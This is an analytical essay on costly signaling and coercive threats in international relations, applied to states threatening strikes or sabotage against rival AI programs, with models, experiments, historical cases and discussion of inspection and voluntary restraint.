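Korea in 1950 is famous because a threat failed. When a threat works, the rival does nothing, and there may be no crisis for historians to study. This selection effect can make threats seem to fail more often than they do.

Suppose states make 1,000 threats. Most look serious, and most of those are real. The rest look doubtful and are more often bluffs. Target states obey the threats that look serious and test the ones that look doubtful.

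| How the threat looks | Threats | Real threats among them | What the target state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 800 | 720 | Complies |
| Doubtful | 200 | 80 | Goes ahead |

If 800 of 1,000 threats stop the target state and the other 200 lead to crises, a historian who studies only the crises will see only the threats that failed.

Only 40 percent of the tested threats in those crises were carried out, but that rate is a good guide only to threats that look as doubtful as the ones other states chose to test. A government that applied it to a serious-looking threat could badly misjudge the risk. It would conclude that it should test the threat, because 40 percent is below the 60 percent cutoff in the earlier example, when the chance of a strike is actually 90 percent.

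Fearon argued in the 1990s that threats backed by strong interests can appear to fail in crises. When a threatening state obviously cares a great deal about a dispute, most rivals avoid challenging it, and only the most determined go ahead. The rivals that a threat would have stopped therefore never start a crisis.

Counting every quiet outcome as a success would overstate how often threats work, because some states that obey a threat never meant to do what it forbade. If that were true of half of the 800 states that obeyed, the threats would have stopped 400 of the 600 states that wanted to go ahead, or 67 percent instead of 80 percent. Iran's restraint after 2012 is hard to count because nobody can say how much uranium it would have stockpiled if Netanyahu had not drawn his red line.

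### What differs for AI programs

Iran's government owned its centrifuges, so it could stay below a limit by ordering technicians to turn uranium into fuel. Private companies own most of the leading AI programs. A government that wanted to stay just short of a rival's red line would first have to find out how close its companies were to it, then persuade or compel them to hold back. Foreign customers also depend on those companies' data centers, so a strike would harm people in countries that had no part in the dispute, unlike a raid on an enrichment plant in the desert.

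Two well-informed Israelis disagreed about whether Iran's uranium had crossed the line, even though inspectors could weigh it. Progress toward automated research can't be measured in a comparable way. Preparations to attack may be just as hard to see. In 1950, China hid several hundred thousand soldiers from aerial reconnaissance, and the lack of visible preparations misled Washington. A team of hackers is much easier to hide, so a lack of visible preparations would be even weaker evidence that no cyberattack was coming.

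Secrecy might help China more than the United States. Slantchev argues that democracies have trouble hiding their resolve because their leaders publicly debate the use of force, and that this can hurt them by giving an opponent time to prepare. If Congress openly supported a strike on Chinese data centers, Beijing would have more reason to believe the threat, and Chinese developers would have time to copy their models to other sites. Chinese leaders could prepare a strike on American data centers with much less public discussion.

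The greatest difference from most past crises is that both countries in a standoff over an AI program would probably have nuclear weapons. The nearest precedent is from 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border and Soviet officials let it be known that Moscow was considering an attack on China's nuclear sites. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and had a small arsenal. Its leaders had been refusing to negotiate, but they took the danger seriously enough to agree to border talks, and that October many of them left Beijing for fear of a surprise attack. The Soviet Union never struck, and historians still disagree about whether it would have. Agreeing to talks was the smallest concession China could make, and it kept building nuclear weapons.

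## Costly signals that the threat is real

Soviet officials hinted in 1969 that Moscow might bomb China's nuclear sites, after the Soviet Union had already spent several years building up its army on the Chinese border. Hints are easy to make, but moving and supplying all those divisions was expensive, and that expense probably made the hints harder to dismiss.

A costly signal is evidence of resolve only if a state that would carry out its threat would send it and a bluffing state would not. If Beijing would buy a new fleet of bombers whether or not it meant to attack American data centers, Washington learns nothing about Beijing's resolve from the purchase, however much the bombers cost.

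### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares two ways a state can make a signal costly. It can sink a cost, by spending money up front that it can't recover whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands, by arranging to suffer a penalty later only if its rival defies it and it then backs down. The usual example of such a penalty is an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and not carrying it out.

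These two kinds of cost differ both in when the state pays and in whether the cost depends on what the state does afterward. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that this leaves two more combinations:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does carrying out the threat change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | A single exercise far from the rival |
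| Installment cost | Later | No | Years of upkeep for a missile base |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, the state recovers some or all of it | Shelters that would save lives in a war |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it backs down | A public promise to strike |

Most real signals combine different types of cost. Quek's example is the American nuclear weapons in Europe. The storage facilities at allied airbases cost about $384 million in total, which is a sunk cost. Quek estimates that keeping the weapons at one base costs about $260 million a year, which is an installment cost. A rival may discount future installments because they are far off and a later government could stop paying them.

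Reducible costs are less familiar, but Quek finds them in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy evacuated military families from the American base at Guantánamo, and Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Both steps would have made a war less painful without helping the United States win it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received the hospital report just before he wrote to propose a settlement. He had also just learned that American forces were on very high alert and that an invasion of Cuba might be close, so it's hard to say how much the hospital report mattered.

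A government that planned to attack a rival's data centers would expect the rival's hackers to retaliate against its hospitals and power grid. It could spend money now to keep them running without outside networks, which would be a reducible cost. The signal would be rather weak, because a government with no plan to attack might take the same precaution. Slowing its own AI program would also be a large sacrifice, but that is better suited to reassuring a rival than to frightening it.

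### Doubt about how much the state fears its rival's AI

The next two cases use invented numbers for illustration. In both, the target state continues its program unless something convinces it to stop, and a strike would prevent all the harm the program would do. A threatening state that expects defiance can strike and accept the losses from striking, or tolerate the program and accept the harm. It will choose the smaller loss, so that loss is also the most it would accept to send a signal that stops the program.

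In the first case, everyone knows that striking would cost the threatening state 40, but the target state doesn't know how much its rival fears its AI.

| Threatening state | Harm from the program | Cost of striking | If the target state defies it | Most it would pay for a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 90 | 40 | Strikes | 40 |
| Unresolved | 30 | 40 | Tolerates the program | 30 |

Only the resolved state will send a signal with a sunk cost between 30 and 40. If the cost is 35, the resolved state ends up 5 better off than if it had to strike. The unresolved state would rather put up with the program than bear that cost to stop it. A target state that sees its rival send the signal therefore knows that the threat is real.

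The target state also benefits from the signal. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that it gains 60 from an unpunished program and loses 40 if its rival strikes, and that it thinks its rival is equally likely to be resolved or unresolved. Without a signal, it continues its program and expects to gain 10 on average. With a signal, it stops if its rival is resolved and continues if its rival is unresolved, gaining 60 in the second case. Its average gain is then 30, and the rival never strikes.

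The resolved rival gains much less, because it has to spend more than 30 to avoid a strike that would cost it 40. It gains only if the target would otherwise have continued. A target that already thought a strike 70 percent likely would stop without a signal, so the resolved rival would do better to save its money.

### Doubt about how much the state fears war

In the second case, everyone knows the program would harm the threatening state by 50, but the target state is unsure how much the threatening state fears the war that might follow a strike.

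| Threatening state | Harm from the program | Cost of striking | If the target state defies it | Most it would pay for a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 50 | 20 | Strikes | 20 |
| Unresolved | 50 | 80 | Tolerates the program | 50 |

Now no sunk cost can distinguish the resolved state from the unresolved one, because the unresolved state would copy any signal that the resolved state was willing to send. A signal with a sunk cost between 20 and 50 would even be a sign of weakness, because only a state unwilling to strike would give up so much to stop the program another way. The resolved state would lose less by striking, so it gains less from being believed.

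Reducible costs don't solve this, because the state recovers its money only if it strikes. If the signal works, it never strikes, so the cost is sunk.

Which case is closer to reality depends on why the target state doubts the threat. If American leaders think Beijing doesn't take superintelligence seriously, an expensive signal could change their minds. If they think Beijing takes it seriously but would never risk nuclear war, the second case applies, and Beijing could spend a fortune without proving them wrong. Wildeford and Delaney raise this second kind of doubt in their main objection to MAIM, that Chinese leaders might prefer American domination to nuclear war.

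### Tying hands

A penalty for backing down can work where a sunk cost fails, but it does so by changing what the unresolved state would do. Suppose the unresolved state in the second case has publicly promised to strike and would lose 20 in prestige if it broke the promise. It would then lose 70 by tolerating the program and 80 by striking, so it would still back down. Any penalty above 30 would make its threat real. With a penalty of 40, for example, it would lose 90 by tolerating the program, so it would strike.

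The target state no longer needs to know which kind of rival it faces, because both kinds would strike. If it understands this, it stops, and neither the strike nor the penalty happens. If it misses the signal, or doesn't believe the penalty is that large, the unresolved state starts a war it would not have started had it kept quiet.

In 1,000 hypothetical disputes of this kind, half the threatening states are resolved, and the target states would continue their programs if they saw no signal. If nobody signals, the 500 resolved states strike. If all the threatening states tie their hands and the target states miss 10 percent of the signals, there are only 100 strikes, but unresolved states carry out 50 of them. If the target states miss 60 percent, there are 600 strikes, more than if nobody had signaled. An unresolved state would still tie its hands, since a 60 percent chance of losing 80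 is slightly better than a certain loss of 50.

In Fearon's formal model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. Leaders in the model never bluff by sending either kind of signal and then failing to respond to a challenge. Real leaders sometimes do, which Fearon treats as a puzzle.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states have avoided tying their hands, both during the Cold War and since, because they want to be able to stay out of "the wrong war". The most extreme way to tie one's hands is to let a machine decide, like the doomsday device in *Dr. Strangelove*, which goes off automatically if the enemy attacks. A state could similarly set up an attack to start automatically whenever a rival's data center showed signs of a dash for superintelligence. The threat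 would be hard to dismiss as a bluff, but with the warning sign in the earlier example, about two-thirds of the automatic attacks would hit projects that were not dashing for superintelligence.

If Reiter is right, even a government that intends to strike will probably leave itself a way out, so a target state that finds a loophole in the threat cannot conclude that the threat is a bluff.

### Deployments and exercises

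Suppose the threatening state moves bombers within range of its rival's data centers, along with tankers to refuel them and aircraft to jam radars. The money is spent whether or not the state strikes, and the deployment makes a strike easier to carry out. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) argues that military mobilization nearly always has both effects, known as sinking costs and tying hands.

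In the second case, a deployment that halved the losses from striking would mean the unresolved state lost 40 by striking instead of 80. It would lose 50 by tolerating the program, so the deployment would give it the resolve to strike.

In Slantchev's model, this can end in war even when nobody misreads anything. The model concerns territory, but its structure fits an AI program quite well. A defender first decides how much to spend on protecting its territory. A challenger then decides how heavily to mobilize, and only the challenger knows how much it wants the territory. The defender can give in or resist, and if it resists, the challenger attacks or backs down.

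In one numerical example, the challenger loses very little by fighting, and it may value the prize at anything from 0 to 100. Its behavior depends on how much it wants the prize:

| Value of the prize to the challenger | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 36 | Does not mobilize | The defender keeps the prize |
| 36 to 55 | Mobilizes enough to fight, but not enough to make the defender give in | War |
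| Above 55 | Mobilizes very heavily | The defender gives in |

The chance of war is 19 percent overall and 30 percent once the challenger has mobilized. A challenger with middling resolve is the most dangerous, because it wants the prize enough to fight but not enough to pay for overwhelming force. In these wars, each side knows the other's threat is believable. The defender knows the challenger will attack but still prefers fighting to giving in.

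Even a credible signal that a strike is coming will not stop an AI program if the target state would rather suffer the strike than stop, perhaps because it expects to rebuild quickly. The threatening state would also have to make the strike more damaging, which would raise the risk of escalation.

Slantchev also finds that deployments can be successful bluffs, contrary to Fearon's result. In another example, fighting costs the challenger much more, so the defender saves money by preparing less. About 13 percent of the challengers that mobilize would back down if the defender resisted, but the defender gives in because the other 87 percent would fight.

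Political scientists still disagree about why visible military moves make threats more believable. Post and Sechser contrast two explanations in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*: the political and reputational harm of backing down, and the shift in military power. The answer would matter to a state with data centers to protect. Better air defenses would weaken the signal if bombers make a threat believable by making a strike easier, but would make less difference if bombers do so because withdrawing them would embarrass the leader who sent them.

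Exercises are usually weaker signals than deployments. Slantchev suggests that an exercise held far from the potential war zone may be one of the few military examples of a pure sunk cost. But armed forces train every year, so a rival should consider only what goes beyond the usual schedule. The scenario exercise that CNAS recommends to Washington would cost even less, and a government that had ruled out strikes could easily run it.

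An exercise near the rival is a stronger signal because it puts forces in position to attack, which also makes it more dangerous. In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine partly with troops it had sent to Belarus for what it called an exercise. A government that remembers this might take an exercise on its border for the start of an attack.

### Published red lines

A leader who publishes a red line hopes rivals will believe it because ignoring a violation would be embarrassing. In August 2012 President Barack Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. A year later a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the U.S. government blamed the Syrian government. Obama asked Congress to approve strikes, then dropped the plan when Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons.

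Obama later acknowledged that backing down had hurt him politically, but that penalty, like the penalty of 20 in the second case, was too small to make him strike. The threat still helped get Syria to hand over its declared stockpile, though Syria later turned out to have kept some weapons.

Quek cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. This is a good reason to doubt that a speech alone would commit a leader firmly enough to make a threat to strike a nuclear power believable.

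An AI red line would probably bind a leader even less than Obama's did. Doctors and chemists can establish whether someone has used nerve gas, but even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could not measure precisely how much faster the company's research had become. The rival would know that a leader who did not want to strike could say its research was not yet fully automated, and that few voters could show otherwise.

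The threatening state could draw its line at something easier to check, such as the number of chips in a single data center. That would make excuses harder, but the rival might automate its research without crossing the line, and the threatening state would have staked its reputation on the wrong limit. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to sabotage a rival for reaching "AGI" would be too empty to influence anyone. Private talks could make the line clearer, but a leader suffers no political damage for abandoning a line that the public never heard about.

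### A limited demonstration of sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that if talks fail, early acts of sabotage would signal to the rival that it has crossed a line. The threatening state might, for example, halt a training run for an hour, leave the data intact and privately admit responsibility. Unlike an announcement, this would prove that its hackers could get in.

Revealing a cyber capability can destroy it. A missile still works after the enemy has seen it, but a cyberattack usually depends on something the defender doesn't know about, such as a software flaw or a stolen password. Once the defender finds out how the attackers got in, it can repair the flaw, change the passwords and search its other systems for the same weakness.

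A fix does not always remove the capability completely. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw that American intelligence had reportedly been exploiting. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable computers around the world whose owners had not installed the fix, including many in British hospitals. An AI laboratory that had just lost an hour of a training run would presumably install a fix faster.

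The loss could also make the demonstration convincing. A state with ten ways into the target state's data centers can easily give one up, while a state with only one would lose its whole capability. The target therefore has some reason to think that a state willing to demonstrate an attack has other ways in. It can't be sure, because a state with only one might use it anyway, gambling that the target will draw that conclusion.

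Even a successful demonstration mostly reveals ability. In the second case, the state that lacks resolve is the one that dreads war, and it might still be willing to hack a data center if it thought hacking would not lead to war. After a small cyberattack, the target should expect more cyberattacks, but it would have learned little about whether its rival would ever launch missiles.

Sabotage can slow a project even if it is anonymous, but it demonstrates a government's resolve only if the target state knows that it was sabotage, who did it and what would make it stop. Claiming responsibility supplies this information but gives up the deniability that makes sabotage unlikely to start a war. A private claim is a reasonable compromise, though the target state could publish it.

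### Whether receivers read signals as senders intend

All of this assumes that the target state notices a costly signal and draws the right conclusion. The experiments give mixed results.

*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports controlled experiments in which some players were randomly assigned high resolve and senders could pay a sunk cost to back up a threat. Resolved senders were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts. In theory, receivers should have been able to tell from the payment exactly which senders were resolved, but they were about as likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. Threats that cost nothing deterred 51 percent of the receivers who got one in an online experiment and 56 percent in a laboratory experiment at MIT.

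Quek's doctoral thesis, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), also finds experimental support for costly signaling among senders but not among receivers. Quek judges the historical evidence inconclusive.

Politicians may be better at reading these signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, and members of the public. Sinking costs and tying hands both affected how resolved each group thought a state was. This is encouraging, but the respondents were judging a short written scenario, in which the signal is hard to miss, whereas Quek's players had to decide what to do and could lose money.

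Quek's later experiments tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war if Country Z did not withdraw from a disputed territory. The signal cost X either 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

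| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Large sunk costs and large penalties for backing down made the threat more believable, but small ones did not. If anything, participants trusted a signal with a small cost or penalty slightly less than one without any, though those differences could be due to chance. This may help explain the earlier result, since the sunk cost in Quek's 2016 experiments was also only 2 on the same scale. Installment costs had the weakest effect, and only reducible costs helped even when they were small.

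The first column is a reason for some caution in comparing the four. When the cost is 0, X loses nothing and recovers nothing whatever it does, so all four groups read about essentially the same situation. Yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, a wider gap than the 0.85 rise from a large sunk cost, so the wording alone evidently mattered a lot. Reducible costs produced the steepest rise partly because they started from the lowest rating, and at a cost of 10 their rating was about the same as that for tied hands.

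A threatening state has more difficulty signaling when the receiver is inattentive. In the first case, a signal that was certain to stop the program was worth 40 to the resolved state and 30 to the unresolved one. If the signal raised the chance of stopping the program by only 20 percentage points, it would be worth 8 and 6. The resolved state would then have to sacrifice more than 6 but less than 8 to send its signal, and no government can measure its rival's fears that precisely.

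Governments that receive real threats also differ from participants in experiments because they have chosen to be in the dispute. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) describes how this selection tends to make them unusually determined. A signal that impressed the average participant might not impress a government that had already decided superintelligence was worth the risk of an attack.

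### A faster or hidden program

A target state that finds a signal convincing might stop its AI program, but it might instead rush to finish before the strike or hide the program where a strike could not reach it. Rushing and hiding are both bad for the threatening state, but they affect signaling in opposite ways.

Suppose that in the second case, a target state that defies a threat also speeds up, so that its program does 70 of harm instead of 50. The unresolved state will not strike, so it would suffer the extra 20 if its threat failed. It should make the threat only if it thinks the chance of success is above 29 percent. The resolved state will strike if defied, so a faster program makes no difference to it as long as it can strike in time. The danger of provoking a race therefore deters bluffers more than it deters resolved states, so even a threat that costs no money is some evidence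 of resolve.

Trager (2010) makes the general argument in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that even a private threat can carry information. Governments know that a threat changes how others see their intentions, which can be dangerous, so they make one only if they are resolved enough to accept that risk. This qualifies the earlier result about cheap talk, which applies when a state loses nothing by speaking.

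Now suppose that the target state hides its program instead, so that the resolved state would lose 45 by striking rather than 20. If the resolved state strikes at once without warning, it still loses only 20. If it warns first, it risks losing 45, so it should warn only if it thinks the warning has more than a 56 percent chance of working. The unresolved state was never going to strike, so it loses nothing if the program is hidden. Hiding therefore discourages honest warnings more than bluffs.

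That silence can lead to war. In some versions of Trager's model, resolved states choose not to reveal their resolve, and the other side finds out only when they fight. A target state that would have stopped after a believable warning might never get one.

The timing of the signal probably affects how the target state responds. Digging an underground data center takes years, so an early signal gives the target state time to hide. A late signal leaves less time for that, but a laboratory close to automating its research can speed up within days by taking chips away from its customers. A late signal also leaves the threatening state less time to strike before the program succeeds.

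Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid any hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. If a rival hardened its program anyway and refused to negotiate or open it to scrutiny, they think other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. That inference is doubtful, because a government with peaceful aims that had just received a convincing threat would also have good reason to protect its data centers. It might not want to negotiate under threat or reveal their locations.

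The target state can also send signals. Delaney suggests that anyone who would rather the United States race ahead than give in to sabotage should want it to harden its data centers, invest in training AI across many sites and credibly commit to severe retaliation. In the first case, even the resolved state would back down if a believable promise of retaliation raised the cost of striking from 40 to above 90.

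The threatening state may already have made it harder for itself to back down. If Beijing had publicly promised to strike and Washington to retaliate, both threats would be more believable, and whichever government backed down would face a penalty.

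## Assurances, restraint and inspection

A target state that believes a threat may still go ahead with its AI program if it expects to be attacked whether or not it stops. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book, Schelling points out that the target must believe both that defiance will be punished and that compliance will keep it safe. The threat "One more step and I shoot" will not stop someone who thinks the gunman will shoot anyway. A target that expects an attack regardless has more reason to do what the threat forbids, and to do it sooner.

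In the simple cutoff model, continuing the program gains the target state 60 if no strike comes and loses it 40 if one does, while stopping is worth 0. If the target puts the chance of a strike at 70 percent, continuing is worth −10 on average, so it does better to stop. But if it also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival will attack even after it stops, again causing a loss of 40, stopping is worth −20 on average. Continuing is then the better choice, even though the threat is as believable as before.

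The threatening state could respond by making its threat more convincing, but it would have to raise the expected chance of a strike on a continuing program from 70 percent to more than 80. Or it could offer an assurance, a believable promise not to attack a rival that complies. Even an imperfect assurance would work if it cut the expected chance of an attack after stopping from 50 percent to less than 25.

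A promise not to bomb laboratories may not be enough, because a target state that stops its AI program may still lose the race. The threatening state would then have to offer some restraint in its own program.

### Why strong states have trouble promising restraint

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that military power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, because a state that would probably win a war can easily make further demands later.

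An experiment in March 2018 tested this by giving 1,028 Americans a fictional crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognize its claim to islands that Japan administers, and threatens to put pressure on American forces in the area if Washington refuses. Participants read different versions, which varied whether China or the United States was the stronger power in the region and whether China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands or had later demanded more. Participants found China's threats more believable and its assurances less believable when China was the stronger power. They found its assurances more believable when it had kept the earlier deal. They were more willing to accept China's demand when they believed both its threats and its assurances.

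The scenario is fairly close to a Chinese threat against an American AI program, though the participants were members of the public and a dispute over a few islands has lower stakes than one over superintelligence. In a real dispute over AI, the target would have to judge assurances, like threats, by what happened in other disputes, and some of those precedents are discouraging. Gaddafi repeatedly sought and received American assurances before he dismantled Libya's nuclear program. As Cebul and colleagues note, the United States arguably broke those assurances when it intervened against him in 2011.

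A show of force can therefore backfire. Suppose the target state thinks a strike is 70 percent likely if it continues its AI program and 20 percent likely if it stops. Continuing is worth −10 and stopping −8, so it stops. The threatening state then moves bombers within range, and those estimates rise to 85 and 70 percent. Continuing is now worth −25 and stopping −28, so the target continues. Moving the bombers made the threat more believable, but it did more to weaken the target's belief that it would be spared if it stopped.

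A threat does not always need an explicit assurance. In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, Kydd and McManus (2017) model both and find that threats are useful in many disputes because they can get a state a better deal within the bargaining range. In the model, assurances are necessary only when there would otherwise be a war, either because the states place too little value on a compromise or because power is shifting between them. An AI race could easily meet both conditions, since a compromise that leaves one side slightly ahead may be worth little to the other if the lead keeps growing.

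In one model, leaders keep public assurances partly because they would lose support at home if they broke them. That is a weak guarantee here, because a government that secretly sabotaged a rival after promising not to might never have to explain itself to its voters.

Hacking creates another difficulty. Schelling observes that an attacker must be able to stop a coercive action when the victim complies, or the victim gains nothing by complying. But if the victim has to keep complying for years, the attacker also needs a way to resume the action. Suppose the threatening state's hackers have access to the systems that cool the target's data centers. If they keep that access, the target remains exposed even after it stops its program, but if they give it up, the threatening state loses its means of punishing the target for starting again.

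The demand should also be clear. Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, that the victim has to know what the attacker wants and may need assurance about what the attacker doesn't want. A target state told to "stop racing" could reasonably wonder whether its rival would next object to ordinary commercial models. Schelling adds that vague or private demands can be less embarrassing to obey, so the threatening state might do best to be precise in private and say little in public.

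### Slowing one's own program

If the state making the threat slowed its own AI work, its rival would have less reason to fear falling behind. Anthropic recently gave a small example of voluntary restraint, although it was not addressing a foreign threat.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. In the statement, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei gives better security and alignment as the main reasons and denies that any incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.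 Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

The delay may have had very little effect on the race. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports results from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay's median effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities is 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because other research at the company continued.

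Amodei also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones, and proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting how much of their computing power companies may spend on making AI more capable. Estimates from the AI Futures Project suggest how much these measures differ:

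| Form of restraint | Estimated delay | What a foreign government would need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities | Whether the run has begun |
| A 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks, to fully automated AI research | Which model the researchers are using |
| A 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months, to fully automated AI research | Which model the researchers are using |
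| A 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year, to an intelligence explosion | How companies divide up their chips |

These are rough forecasts about different milestones, from a group that favors slowing down. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

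The pretraining delay has several weaknesses as a signal to Beijing. A company determined to win the race would also want better security, because it makes models harder to steal. Outsiders also can't easily judge how much the company gives up by delaying. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. That is only weak evidence that the company gave up little, because the essay announcing the delay contained other announcements and the shares had recently fallen.

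The message of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* is also mixed. Amodei (2026) wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety but keep its controls on exports to China. Amodei rejects a pause and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A Chinese official could reasonably read the delay as a way to win the race more safely. Even if that official fully trusted Anthropic's word, OpenAI and Google could still be speeding up.

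*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model as a costly signal of its concern for safety. Anthropic released the model only after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and gave up revenue by waiting. Anyone could see that Claude was not on sale, but a foreign government has no such easy way to tell that a company has not started a training run.

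A nationwide pause would be a much stronger signal. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development soon, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a shared slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. This makes a slowdown less risky for Washington but also a smaller sacrifice, so Beijing might be less impressed by it.

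### Advance notice and inspection

Inspection could give a rival evidence that an announcement cannot, but governments must decide how much to reveal. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls the negotiations in early 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed sending inspectors. The Soviet leader offered three visits a year and Washington wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

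Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to alter. A jointly run office would compare the records with lists of chips and could ask for access if something looked wrong. Chips might eventually produce cryptographic proof of how an operator had used them, without disclosing the training method.

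Both countries could continue building AI under such an agreement, so it would restrict them less than a limit would. Daley thinks it is most plausible if neither side expects a small lead to last. A state that expected its lead to become decisive would have little reason to join, and its rival would have the most to fear.

Advance notice would remove many false alarms. In the earlier example, a warning sign appeared in 45 dashes for superintelligence and 95 other projects, so 32 percent of alarms were real. If companies had declared four-fifths of the other projects and inspectors had confirmed the declarations, only 19 of those projects would still cause alarm, and 70 percent of the remaining alarms would be real. A threatening state that would lose 50 by striking and 100 by letting a dash succeed would wait at 32 percent but strike at 70. A company that forgot to declare a harmless project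 under a notice agreement could therefore put its country in more danger than it would be in without the agreement.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that states would accept effective inspections of AI. Inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but AI is used throughout the civilian economy and the armed forces, and an inspector who could confirm what a laboratory was training would probably also see valuable algorithms and data. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. This could reduce fears about particular weapons, but it would do less to reduce fears about superintelligence, which a civilian laboratory might build first.

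Some proposals are designed to reveal less. Larsen and Dean want companies to report what share of their computing power goes to each purpose, with independent auditors checking the figures. In their illustration, a company cuts the share for making AI more capable from 64 percent to 19 percent. A rival would learn how much of its computing power the company was devoting to more capable AI without seeing its code. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI inspectors that examine a site and report only whether it is complying. But the rival would have to trust the inspector, which could be hacked or badly designed.

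### When an inspection causes alarm

An accurate inspection could also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Suppose the threatening state would lose 100 if its rival reached superintelligence and 20 if it struck first. It therefore strikes if it thinks the chance that its rival is about to succeed is above 20 percent. Suppose its suspicions are accurate on average, and inspectors always discover the truth. In 1,000 such cases:

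| Suspicion before any inspection | Attacks without inspection | Attacks after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0 | 100 |
| 30 percent | 1,000 | 300 |

Inspection prevents 700 mistaken attacks when the threatening state is already suspicious. When that state is fairly relaxed, inspection causes 100 attacks, all on rivals that really were close. METR's review of Anthropic suggests how inspection could alarm a relaxed state. A foreign government that had accepted the company's August statement about its research would have had more reason to worry after reading METR's November estimate.

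A target state that was close to superintelligence could refuse inspection, but if every state with nothing to hide accepted, refusing would reveal that it was close. The danger is smaller if inspections begin before either side has made much progress, since neither refusal nor acceptance would then suggest that success was near. Governments can also agree on a less drastic response to bad news than a strike, such as a temporary halt while they talk. Daley's agreement would define a serious breach and its consequences in advance.

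If the target state has really halted its most dangerous research, inspectors should find nothing new to fear. Under an agreement that requires only advance notice, however, both programs keep progressing, and honest reports may become more alarming every month.

Inspectors also learn things that would help an attacker. Satellites can already locate most large data centers, but an inspector might discover which building matters most or how the cooling works. Karl Mueller, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that openness may reduce a rival's suspicion but also improve its ability to attack.

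### Alternatives to threatening a strike

Mueller describes three ways a leading AI state can avoid a preventive attack. It can protect its program, for instance by hiding data centers or keeping spare capacity, so that an attack would achieve little. It can threaten to punish an attacker. Or it can reassure and reward its rival, so that leaving the program alone looks better than attacking it.

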